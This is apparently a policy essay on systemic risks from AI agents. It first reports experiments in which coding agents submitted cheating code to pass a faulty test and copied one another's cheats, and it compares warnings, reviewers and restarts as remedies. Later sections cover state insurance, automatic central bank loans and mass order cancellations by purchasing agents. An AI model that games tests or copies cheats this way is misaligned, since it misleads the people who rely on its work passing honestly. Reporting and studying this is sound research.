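Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others always submitted honest code, which left 191 agents free to choose. They got no feedback on whether any code had been accepted. On one problem, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This gap does not measure copying alone, because Vaid did not control which agents had cheating neighbours, apart from those next to the planted cheater.

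Isolating the planted cheater would not have been enough. About 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated, but only six could see the planted agent's code, so at least 15 cheated without its example. Another experiment suggests that seeing honest work fail led them to cheat. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw no earlier work. More agents would probably have cheated until someone fixed the test.

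Warnings reduced cheating, especially when they came early. When the honest agents in the networks announced that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In a smaller experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Detecting cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record also cheated.

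Replacing an agent seems to work better than correcting it. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time. Fresh agents that received only their predecessors' notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% among agents with no such history. An operator who finds a bad practice should therefore fix its cause, warn the other agents and restart those that saw it. Deleting the bad examples may also help, but Vaid did not test that.

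The results may not apply to other kinds of work. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. On the second problem Vaid gave the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time. A mixture of models might therefore slow the spread of cheating, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

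### The state as insurer of last resort

Private insurers can pay for some of the damage that agents do. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists random losses and a limit on the largest possible loss among the conditions for insurance. Losses from a failure that hits thousands of companies through one model may have no such limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests copying the American scheme for nuclear accidents, in which ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry shares about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If an accident cost $30 billion, the government would pay about $16.5 billion.

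*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the state cover disasters that private insurers cannot, and charge developers a compulsory fee based on the estimated risk each time they train a large model. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage, a fair fee would be $50 million, and a developer that halved the risk would save $25 million. Nuclear operators, by contrast, paid a fee based on the size of the plant, so running it more safely did not lower the fee.

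To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory this rewards honesty, but honest experts can still be wrong, and they have few past AI disasters to learn from. If they put the chance at 1 in 10,000 when it was really 1 in 1,000, the developer would pay a tenth of the proper fee.

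*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses and companies with the profits. Trout replies that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster, so they already bear this risk and charge nothing for it. I find that convincing for large but survivable losses. Trout accepts that no government could pay for a catastrophe that threatened human survival, although charging for the risk might still make one less likely. Insurance pays after the damage is done, so it also does little to contain a failure in progress.

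### Automatic central bank loans

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks commit to lending automatically when market indicators cross a preset threshold. Important firms other than banks might also need access to these loans.

Suppose a bank's AI can sell some bonds now at a $2 million loss. If it holds them, it loses $20 million if a crisis follows and the central bank doesn't lend in time, and nothing otherwise. The AI estimates a 30% chance of a crisis. If it also estimates a 50% chance that help would arrive in time, holding costs $3 million on average, so it sells. If automatic lending raises that chance to 80%, holding costs only $1.2 million on average, so it keeps the bonds. When many banks make the same choice, the crisis may never start and the central bank may not have to lend, as with the barely used promises of 2012 and 2020.

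A price trigger would set off central bank lending in a justified fall in prices as well as in a panic. The central bank could therefore lend to an insolvent bank, and lose money, before anyone had checked its books. A trader could also set off the lending by pushing down the price in a thin market. Danielsson and Uthemann would require collateral and haircuts agreed in advance, which limit the loss but don't remove the incentive to rely on the facility.

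Automatic lending also prevents officials from letting a small crisis run its course. *The global financial system in 2026* (Danielsson, 2026) argues that fighting every crisis leaves less capacity for the one that matters, although loans that borrowers repay use up little of it. A high threshold for lending and loans of only a day or two would give officials time to take over.

### When purchasing agents all cancel at once

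Suppose a wholesaler delivers $10 million of food a day to 1,000 shops, each of which orders $10,000. Agents at 800 of the shops use the same model. After a false report that the wholesaler's food is contaminated, all 800 agents cancel their orders and turn to rival wholesalers. The rivals can supply only $2 million more a day, so 600 shops get nothing while $8 million of good food sits in a warehouse. As in a run on a solvent bank, cancelling is reasonable for each agent if the report seems credible or the others seem likely to act on it.

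| Time | Most useful measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Automatic hold once cancellations reach 5% of the day's orders | 50 shops cancel instead of 800 |
| First hour | Close the agent channel and correct the report | Shop staff can still order by phone |
| Before the lorries leave | Roll back the cancellations | Most shops get their food |
| Next two days | A loan to the wholesaler | It can keep paying farmers and drivers |
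| Weeks later | Insurance | It pays for food that spoiled |

The hold takes the least effort, because it takes effect before most of the agents have cancelled and doesn't require anyone to know who runs them. Identifiers become useful in the first hour, when the wholesaler needs to reach the agents' owners. A rollback works only if the rivals also release the shops' new orders. Otherwise some shops would receive two deliveries and others none.

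If these measures fail, the wholesaler needs money. With $15 million in cash, daily costs of $9 million and daily sales of $2 million, it can last about two days. An ordinary bank could lend to it. The central bank would be needed only if many suppliers ran short together and their banks stopped lending. Asking the developer to shut down the model would be a poor choice, because a shutdown would also stop agents that order medicine for hospitals.

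All of this assumes that someone can establish within hours that the report is false. If the food is contaminated, the agents were right to cancel, and a rollback would deliver it to 800 shops.
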